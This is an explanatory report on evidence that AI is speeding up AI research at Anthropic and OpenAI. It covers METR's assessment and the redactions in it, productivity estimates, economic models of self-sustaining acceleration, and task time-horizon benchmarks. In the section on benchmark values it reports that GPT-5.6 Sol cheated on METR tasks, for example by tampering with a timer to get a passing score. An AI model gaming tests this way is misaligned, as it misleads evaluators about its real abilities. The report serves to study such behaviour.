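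Outsiders can't get much further with this question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. METR says that the public now has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

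Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the exact causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He also called the information commercially sensitive. Outsiders can partly check the 1.9, which comes from a simple calculation on a named index, by using scores for Anthropic's public models, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the 80%.

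METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next 12 months: shortages of new algorithmic ideas, computing for training or experiments, or data. It found no evidence of a significant one. METR isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't see which came closest to being significant.

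### The steady public trend

Ramez Naam argued the opposite in a September 2026 essay called *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He read even OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His view has some support from Epoch AI's public index, the ECI. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is at most slightly faster than the trend, even though by August 2026 OpenAI's agents were running for three times as many hours as its researchers worked.

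nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong, responds to METR's report directly and has a more damaging objection. The ECI frontier did speed up, by a factor of about two, but in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That acceleration was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show nothing like it in 2024. They have their own break in late 2025, of about the same size, with a roughly straight line on either side. So the industry's frontier has not sped up twice. Two companies have each sped up once, about a year apart.

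Nobody credited agents with OpenAI's 2024 break, because agents weren't good enough then. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's break shouldn't have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning. In this method, a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. On this account, Anthropic just adopted the method later.

The usual reply to the sceptics is that they consider only public models. If the chart shows only those, thezvi concedes, one can argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was a one-time jump and that the rate of progress has otherwise not changed, but thezvi considers that reading untenable once the internal models are added. This is a fair answer to Naam, who wrote before METR had published anything about Models 2, 3 and 4. It doesn't answer nostalgebraist, who sees the break in the ordinary ECI without any internal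 models and doubts only its cause.

METR's finding on computing is more relevant. A company that came late to large-scale RL would presumably increase its RL computing very quickly, and METR had training figures for many separate areas of work. But Anthropic could also have caught up through better methods or better practice problems, which would not show up in a computing figure. If Anthropic was catching up, its line should stay straight at the new slope from here on, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is instead speeding up the research that improves AI, Anthropic's line should keep getting steeper, and OpenAI's should start to steepen too, since most of the growth in its researchers' use of agents came after July 2026.

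One year of data from one company can't settle whether AI use has made AI progress faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update on public models from 20 November, reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based evaluations had already saturated by the summer, meaning that the models scored too near the top for the tests to tell them apart. Scores are least reliable for the newest models, which are the ones needed to tell whether progress is still accelerating.

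### How much more researchers get done

If AI causes most of Anthropic's acceleration, the people using it must be getting much more done. The available estimates of this uplift come from staff reports, controlled trials and asking researchers what they would give up to keep their agents.

| Evidence | People | Finding | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Anthropic staff, October 2026 | About 12 times as productive with AI | 12 |
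| Controlled trial | Experienced open-source developers, early 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer with AI | 0.84 |
| Trade-off survey | OpenAI researchers, 2026 | Would accept 40% fewer staff to keep agents | 1.7 |

The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls of people using Anthropic's most capable internal model. It is double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company. If the figure were accurate, 100 researchers would now be doing the work of 1,200, and it would be strange for the pace of progress only to double. Researchers' uplift normally exceeds the acceleration it produces, but a gap this wide suggests that the reports are also inflated.

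Trials can measure productivity without relying on people's own judgments of it. In 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, with each task randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. The tasks with AI took longer. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it provides little evidence about today's agents, but it is still a good reason not to trust people's impressions of their own productivity.

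When METR repeated the trial, its method became less reliable because developers chose which tasks to submit, and some held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI (METR, 2026). One said he avoided submitting issues that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. The data therefore leave out tasks that AI makes ten times faster. Since a trial of this design can only include tasks that people are willing to do both with and without AI, it will understate the speedup more as AI becomes more useful.

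OpenAI's trade-off survey avoids this by asking researchers to weigh their agents against something they know well, the size of the staff. Suppose 100 people without agents produce 100 units of research, and the largest staff cut researchers would accept to keep the agents is 40%. Then 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without, which implies that each of the 60 produces about 1.7 units (100/60).

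The calculation assumes that output rises in proportion to headcount. Adding people to a research organisation often raises output by less than that, because they wait for the same computers and pursue the same ideas. If output grew only with the square root of headcount, losing 40% of the staff would reduce output by about 23%, and the agents would need an uplift of only about 1.3 to make up for it. The answer is still an opinion about a hypothetical, but it is more careful than a number typed into Slack because the respondent has to imagine losing colleagues.

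Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, makes another estimate of the speedup, based on Anthropic's statement that its engineers merge eight times as much code as before. He calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried gives an uplift above two from coding agents alone. A simple textbook model illustrates the idea. Suppose code contributes a third of the value of research, meaning that multiplying the code by some factor multiplies the research by the cube root of that factor. Eight times as much code would then produce twice as much research.

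The estimate's weak point is the quality of the lines of code. If half of the present code adds nothing, the factor falls from eight to four and the uplift falls to about 1.6. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no one else did.

The middle estimates run from about 1.3 to a little over 2. METR's 80% implies that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast. If uplift at Anthropic were only 1.7, almost all of it would have to turn into better models, which is hard to believe of any organisation. So either Anthropic's researchers gain more from AI than OpenAI's said they did, or METR overestimates AI's contribution. The first is plausible because Anthropic's staff were using stronger internal models by October, but the published evidence doesn't rule out the second.

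### Anthropic's own line

The size of the acceleration matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of capability progress, or, as Rodriguez puts it, packs two years of progress into one. By the time it reaches that threshold, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

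In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as very low. In its review that May, METR agreed with the rating but not the argument for it, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it. Anthropic addressed that possibility in its next Risk Report, on 14 August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

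METR also saw a private version of the August report, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's own estimate of the speedup rose over the autumn, from 1.5 or more in September's system card for Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR (2026) also tested Opus 5.5 before its release, over ten working days on five tasks, one of them a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.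 Testing a model helps mostly with the first question, but answering the second requires records of what the company was doing, which is why the longer assessment mattered.

After that assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of it and of Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Whether she is right depends partly on what has to double. On the simplest reading, it is the overall pace of progress, and Anthropic is at or very near the threshold because its pace is about twice what it was. If AI alone has to double the pace, the central figures fall short, at about 1.6. But those figures assume that Anthropic's pace would have risen slightly without AI. If it would have slowed instead, as METR's point about diminishing returns suggests it might, AI's contribution is larger and could well exceed a factor of two.

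Anthropic has since conceded the main point in the prospectus for its share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording changed. An earlier version said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. The amendment filed on 10 November said that Anthropic had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on anything it had observed in current ones. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, said that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns where the company's research is heading.

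McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would report "in the coming weeks" on its own analysis of its pace and its position against the policy. By 24 November the company's public warnings had gone further than the threshold. The reading list for Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) includes a TechCrunch story with a headline about Anthropic warning that it is "very close" to recursive self-improvement. That warning is a forecast, as the determination in the prospectus largely is. The measured part of the case is still the AECI slope, and the case also depends on a judgement about the slope's causes that only METR and Anthropic can check.

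## Why faster researchers may not mean faster research

Anthropic's staff said in October 2026 that AI made them about 12 times as productive, yet METR estimated that the company's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before. Exaggeration probably explains part of the gap. But the gap could be this large even if every answer were accurate, because research also includes steps that faster workers can't speed up, such as a three-week training run.

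### The part that stays slow

Amdahl's law gives the arithmetic for a project in which AI speeds up only some of the work. Let f be the fraction of the project's original time that AI affects, and s the factor by which AI speeds up that fraction. Then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Inside the brackets, 1 − f is the time the unaffected work still takes, and f ÷ s is the time the sped-up work now takes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 50 spent writing code and 50 spent waiting for training runs. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the coding takes about 4 days and the whole project about 54, an overall speedup of about 1.8. If coding had taken 80 of the 100 days, the project would shrink to about 27 days, a speedup of about 3.8. Even if the coding took no time, the speedup would be only 2 in the first case and 5 in the second.

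An engineer on the 50-day version could truthfully report a twelvefold gain on the work she uses AI for, even though her project finishes less than twice as fast. What the 12 means therefore depends on which hours people had in mind when they answered the Slack poll, which the poll results don't show.

Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same, so in one respect it underestimates how much faster coding speeds up research. When code takes almost no time to write, a researcher can write more of it, such as a small simulation that rules out a bad idea before anyone tests it on the big computers. But the law can also overestimate the speedup. If everyone in the laboratory finishes coding in four days, they all join the queue for the same chips, and the 50 days of waiting may become 70.

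### Researchers and chips

Economists deal with both problems by asking how well one input can replace another. For AI research the main inputs are labour, from people or agents, and computing for experiments. The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily a laboratory can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If σ stays constant and the two inputs have equal weight, a standard formula is

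output = (½ L^r + ½ C^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

L and C are labour and computing as multiples of their starting levels. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C. The table shows what happens if labour rises twelvefold and computing doesn't change.

| Elasticity (σ) | Research output | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 times | None |
| 1 | 3.5 times | None |
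| 0.5 | 1.85 times | 2 times |

At 0.5, the formula gives the same result as Amdahl's law with f = 0.5. At 2, researchers can work around most of a chip shortage, so twelve times the labour speeds up research a great deal.

These are illustrations, and the equal weights are arbitrary. Nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu tried to produce one in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a larger paper they both worked on with seven other economists, calls those findings inconclusive. Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. Researchers can save computing by testing on small models only if the results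 reliably predict what will happen on large ones.

To learn more, the paper recommends asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. OpenAI has asked something similar. It reports that the median researcher in its survey would give up 40% of team headcount to keep coding agents for three months, and that the median answer to a separate question about computing was 30%. This suggests that researchers would find losing 30% of their computing about as bad as losing 40% of their colleagues.

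If σ is 1 and the weights of labour and computing add up to one, these answers imply a weight of about 0.41 for labour and 0.59 for computing. A team that lost 40% of its people would then still produce 81% of its former output, so agents that made up for the loss would raise output by about 23%. If output depended on labour alone, the headcount answer would imply a 70% increase. The calculation relies on two medians from 101 people, and a team can probably spare colleagues more easily for three months than for three years.

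A recent episode at OpenAI suggests that its researchers have more experiments to run than its chips can handle. On 7 August, the company restricted where its Astra model could run because of evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, according to OpenAI. If OpenAI had been short of ideas or staff, more of that capacity would have sat idle. However, the figures don't show how valuable the replacement work was, and people may have launched whatever was ready.

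In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The number rose as adoption of Codex, the company's coding agent, grew. But OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over the same period, so it's unclear from the count how much of the rise came from Codex and how much from the extra computing power.

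Labour from agents is now growing much faster than computing can. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases its estimate on the list-price value of researchers' recent use. The world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months. Agents also need chips to run. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it had been at most 1% before. As that share grows, agents start to compete for computing with the experiments they are supposed to speed up.

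METR judges that AI use accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that computing deserves part of that credit. A company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing. The argument uses Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, though Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If labour and computing both rise to 1.9 times what they would have been, progress becomes 1.9 times as fast. The extra labour alone would have made it 1.42 times as fast, which is 47% of the increase. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below 50%.

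METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that finding doesn't by itself cover the compute researchers use for experiments. Whether the extra chips count as a separate cause is partly a matter of definition, since on Tadepalli's account Anthropic would have wanted them because AI had made its researchers faster. The distinction matters more for policy, because if the speedup needs the chips, rules restricting R&D compute would slow it. Tadepalli thinks the result favours such rules.

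### Getting more from the same chips

The best reply to this argument is that the same number of chips can produce more research. Suppose a laboratory has room for 100 experiments a month. Bugs ruin 40 of them, another 40 test ideas that a careful reader of the literature would have rejected, and researchers learn something from the remaining 20. Agents that caught the bugs and did the reading could raise the number of useful experiments several times over without new chips. They could also stop hopeless runs early, or find a small experiment that answers the same question as a large one.

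More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs. Cunningham and colleagues note that training a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, took about 700 times less computing in 2026 than in 2019. At that rate, a run that once occupied a cluster for a week would now take about 15 minutes on the same cluster. This saves researchers an enormous amount of computing if they can learn what they need from models of that size, but the saving largely disappears if they have to experiment near the frontier, because frontier training runs have grown as well.

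The paper discusses Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that pre-training efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. This suggests that many algorithmic improvements pay off fully only in large training runs. The paper also works through an extreme version in which better algorithms raise capabilities only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. But companies may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have large runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit small ones.

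The supply of chips can also grow over several years, because more capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more computing. Adding chips is slower than improving algorithms, and it depends on power, capital and public consent. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

### When the feedback would sustain itself

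Even a modest speedup from today's agents could be the start of much faster progress at a laboratory, if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Cunningham and colleagues model when this would happen. In their basic model, researchers and AI together make algorithms more efficient, which makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort. They avoid the term recursive self-improvement (RSI), which people use too loosely, and ask instead about *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the supply of people, chips and other outside inputs stops growing.

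In this model, full automation does not guarantee Good's intelligence explosion. Even with AI doing all the research, progress could slow down if each discovery made the next one harder by more than the resulting improvement in AI could offset.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds one:

- the return to research, which is how many percent algorithmic efficiency grows for each percent of growth in research effort;
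- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's capability index;
- the number of index points that come from a given proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency.

The paper estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so it puts the return to research at about 1. It uses 6.5 for the third quantity, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven index points. The loop therefore sustains itself if those seven points roughly triple research effort, which requires each point to add about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

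Comparing two models gives a rough estimate of how much each point adds to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding agents had no clear effect on engineers' speed. In an Anthropic survey in spring 2026, staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the authors conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough. They consider even 9% generous, since staff probably overstated their gains and labour is only one part of research effort.

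This calculation is very rough. The fourfold figure comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. More important, the conclusion depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The paper uses a threefold improvement per year, but it also lists an estimate by Ho (2026) of tenfold per year for all stages of development. Using the tenfold estimate doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% that the paper treats as an upper estimate. If staff were only twice as productive, each point would add about 4% and the condition would fail with either estimate.

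An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. At 15% per point, five points double the research effort. The gain that Anthropic's staff reported doubled between Mythos 5 and the internal model they used in October, so if fewer than five points separate the two models, the raw answers would put Anthropic over the threshold. Those answers are weak evidence, so this mainly shows how sensitive the test is, rather than whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The authors expect the effect of each point to keep growing, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

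In a note for METR (2026), two of them, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They also reviewed the likely bottlenecks, including data, experiments and computing, and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. Better numbers would have to come from the companies. For example, the share of research spending that goes to running AI would help show how much research effort depends on AI's capabilities, but no public data on it exist.

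A laboratory might not notice when its AI research became self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same contest between feedback and rising difficulty with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The effects of each small improvement grow from one generation of models to the next if the number is above one, and fade if it is below one. Early in an epidemic, each patient may already infect more than one other person while the total number of cases is still tiny. The number for AI research could likewise rise above one before anyone saw progress speed up. A flood of new chips can also produce rapid progress while the number is well below one.

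### Running out of easy improvements

In older industries, from farming to chipmaking, steady progress has taken ever more research effort because good ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) apply this to agents in an "apple-picking" model, in which each new AI model quickly finds the improvements within its reach and then very few more, however long it runs. One agent may achieve as much as a researcher does in a week, but two agents achieve less than two researchers because they go after the same improvements. A laboratory therefore does best to let agents make the improvements they can, then go back to paying people until a stronger AI model arrives that can find more.

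Results from early 2026 are consistent with this. In March Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let an agent tune the training of a small language model for about two days. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, together cutting the training time by about 11%. Karpathy considered the gains real but not yet novel research. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, Muon, a new training method developed by people, cut the time by 21%, while two contributions from AI systems cut it by about 1% each. Stronger models have come out since, but such tests call for caution because, as METR said in July, agents may solve textbook problems well without being able to improve the highly optimized algorithms that frontier companies use.

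Cunningham and colleagues add that a burst of progress can end while agents are still getting better at their part. Suppose half of the computing used in training goes to a process that agents can optimize and half to one that they can't. Even if agents eliminated all the computing in their half, the total would fall by only half. Some improvements also have a natural limit. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, whereas other algorithms have improved by factors of hundreds.

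The strongest reply to the apple-picking model is that improvements beyond agents' reach don't stay there for long. Companies release new models every few months, and an idea like Muon leaves many small adjustments for agents to find. Progress could then look smooth and fast even though each AI model soon runs out of improvements it can find. The apple-picking model also assumes that people remain better at finding deep ideas. If agents learn to find those too, research won't have to wait for people to find them.

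Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay against the *AI 2027* forecast, doubts that AI agents will soon learn the intuition that machine learning research relies on. It describes this research as messy, with researchers poking around in data, building intuitions and gambling on large runs because of a lingering feeling. Agents are good at improving a narrow score by trial and error, but such work rarely produces the idea for a new kind of model. In one of the essay's examples, the Tülu 3 project, a small set of synthetic instruction-following data unexpectedly improved the model's mathematics. The essay argues that this was a lucky find, which an agent would not have reached by improving a score step by step.

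Some of the essay's predictions now look less accurate. It predicted no obvious acceleration, and called it unlikely that companies would give automated researchers free rein over billions of dollars' worth of computing. METR has since measured a speedup at Anthropic, and Google says agents manage part of its experiment budget, though that is still far from free rein. The essay's point about messy research has held up better, because higher scores on tidy problems can't refute it.

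A reader commenting on the essay replies that *AI 2027* already accepts most of this. The forecast gets its largest speedups from systems that beat people at all of AI research, including the messy work with data. It assumes that people without AI help would need about five years to get from superhuman coders to such systems. It also expects output to rise proportionally less than labour. By the commenter's account, the forecast has one fifth of a company's computing run 200,000 copies at 40 times human speed, the equivalent of eight million researchers, and expects them to speed up AI research about 25 times.

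## How long a task models complete without help

*AI 2027* and many other forecasts measure AI progress by the length of the tasks models can complete on their own. Much of their data comes from a chart that METR has published since March 2025. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the *AI 2027* team calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". On METR's newest tasks, the best models reportedly complete work that takes a person about a week. But OpenAI's agents, left alone, still fail more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

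### From human times to a time horizon

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. For its original paper, it paid skilled people to try the tasks, with extra money for speed or success. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. According to emptysqua.re, a blog that reviewed the paper, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. A single slow person affects it less than they would affect an ordinary average. Models then try the same tasks with no time limit and fail only by submitting a wrong answer.

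A task's length is estimated only from the times of people who complete it. This probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, because anyone who would have needed, say, ten hours has dropped out. The models' horizons therefore look a little shorter too.

Models usually do worse on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results to describe how much worse. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that hosts the chart, explains that the curve is logistic. One way to write it is

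chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Only the ratio of t to h matters, so going from 10 minutes to 20 minutes has the same effect on the odds as going from 10 hours to 20 hours.

The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length t where (t ÷ h)^k = 1/4, so its 80% horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/k). That is a quarter of the 50% horizon if k is 1, and about a tenth if k is 0.6. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. A manager who read only the 50% estimate might give the model a full day's work and underestimate how often it would fail.

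### Benchmark values in 2026

METR can estimate a horizon precisely only if the model fails a fair number of the longer tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, which left little evidence of where its limit was. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

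In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, and the revised horizons mostly stayed within the old margins of error. But in its February progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that the larger set was already nearly too easy. The next record, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was therefore only a lower bound of "at least 16 hours". METR couldn't give a higher figure because only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

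METR couldn't produce a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. A model cheats when it gets a passing score without doing what the task requires, for example by tampering with the timer instead of making a program faster. In June, METR published three values for the model's horizon, each based on a different way of scoring the runs in which it cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon |
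|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done those tasks without cheating. Leaving them out assumes that those tasks were no harder for it than the rest. If the model cheated mainly where it was stuck, leaving them out removes many of its failures and overstates its ability. Counting them as successes measures only whether the model can get a passing score, not whether it can do the task as intended. METR said it did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. The largest is nearly seven working weeks, far longer than almost any task in the set, so METR could only have reached it by extending the fitted curve well past its data.

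Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and more open-ended tasks, on some of which models still fall short of people. The main new figure is third-hand and comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Faisal cites The Information's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the one-week figure refers to METR's usual 50% success rate, the best models' horizon is now about 40 hours.

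### Success on OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI measures how often agents complete tasks that its researchers actually gave them, which is closer to the AI research work in dispute. From March to October 2026, the share of these tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

There were too many sessions to check by hand, so OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI system that sorts the sessions by outcome, according to the appendix and chart notes of its September report. OpenAI also estimated how long a person would have needed for each task. It counted only tasks whose outcomes it could determine and dropped any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The company changed its methods somewhat for the November figures.

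Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably raises the success rate, because the tasks with clear outcomes are likely to resemble METR's checkable ones, on which models do best. It is much easier to tell whether an agent got a crashed job running again than whether it explained a strange result correctly.

The averages also don't show the large differences between kinds of work. The figures in the table come from OpenAI's November report, two of them as cited in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

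| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. Task length may explain some of this spread, since answering a question usually takes less time than building an environment. But the rates for monitoring and launching the same training runs are 44 points apart. A likely reason is that mistakes do more harm at launch. An agent that misreads a chart while monitoring can look again ten minutes later, but one wrong setting at launch can spoil the whole run.

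Agents do surprisingly badly at writing serving code, given that programming is supposed to be what they do best. Serving code has to work with a company's own hardware and systems, stay available to users while engineers change it, and run fast as well as correctly. A benchmark task would normally leave out most of these requirements.

METR's curve gives a rough way to put OpenAI's figures on the same scale. If we represent each range by its geometric midpoint (2.8 hours for the shorter and 5.7 hours for the longer), we can calculate h and k from the two success rates.

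| Rough horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 80% values are especially uncertain because they extend the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of 15 minutes. In March, doubling a task's length doubled the odds that an agent would fail, but by October it raised those odds by only about 60%. Agents had improved most on the longer tasks, so length had become a weaker predictor of success.

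### Why the benchmark gives longer horizons

A 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks is about 18 times as long as a horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes on OpenAI's. Several differences between the measurements widen this gap, and a few narrow it.

METR's tasks are cleaner than real ones, which makes the time horizon measured on them longer than it would be on real work. In a list of differences that Witkin quotes at length, METR notes that its tasks are scored automatically, that they involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and that in few of them is a resource scarce or does a mistake have serious consequences.

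Automatic scoring can greatly overstate how much usable work a model produces. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real issues from software projects, and its changes passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. Reviewers examined 15 of its changes by hand and found none that could be merged without further work. The model dates from early 2025, so the gap between passing tests and being ready to merge may be different for today's models. OpenAI's classifier could make a similar mistake, since agents sometimes hand in work that looks complete but isn't. In that case, even the 46% would be too high.

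Missing context affects both measurements. An agent working inside OpenAI may not know that a colleague tried the same fix last month or that a particular cluster is unreliable, and this lowers its success rate. METR's tasks need less background of this kind, but the people who set the human times were also new to the problems. If a bug takes an outsider three hours to fix and the engineer who wrote the code twenty minutes, METR would credit a model that fixed it with completing a three-hour task.

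Naam reports that experts in a task's field may be up to ten times as fast as the general programmers whose times METR uses. If OpenAI estimates task lengths for someone who already knows the code, this difference could account for most of the eighteenfold gap, leaving a factor of about two. If the estimates are for a capable outsider, something else must explain nearly all of the gap. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing a sample of tasks with their estimated lengths, so that outside engineers could time themselves on them.

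Researchers also give agents some tasks that nobody could complete. A researcher may ask what caused a drop in a score when the drop was noise, or a tool the agent needs may be broken. These tasks lower the success rate at OpenAI, whereas benchmark designers try to remove them.

OpenAI's autonomous success rate counts only tasks that agents finished without human intervention, which lowers it further. In its September data, people had intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so including those tasks would at least double the success rate. Some interventions rescue an agent that has gone wrong, while others only pass on news, such as a change in the team's plans. Both take some of the researcher's time, but only a rescue shows that the agent was failing. METR's benchmark avoids this ambiguity because nobody talks to the model during a task.

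Changes in the mix of tasks can raise or lower OpenAI's figures. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) includes the company's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. For example, if half the tasks of a given length are monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and half are serving code, with a 25% success rate, the overall rate is 52%. If researchers then shift the split to 70% monitoring and 30% serving code, the overall rate rises to about 63% even though no model has improved.

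Researchers may also become more ambitious as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who had submitted at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. These requests don't lower the rate for two-to-four-hour tasks, because they are counted in a different range. But people who are willing to delegate longer tasks probably also delegate harder short ones.

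Random errors in estimated task length mainly reduce the 80% horizon. Suppose agents always complete tasks that take a person less than an hour and always fail longer ones. With perfect estimates, both horizons would be one hour. If the estimates are often too high or too low by a factor of two, some tasks labelled 40 minutes really take 80, and the agents fail those. The 80% horizon then falls well below an hour, while the 50% horizon hardly moves, because the errors roughly cancel there. Estimates that are consistently too high lengthen both horizons, because agents get credit for more human work than they replaced.

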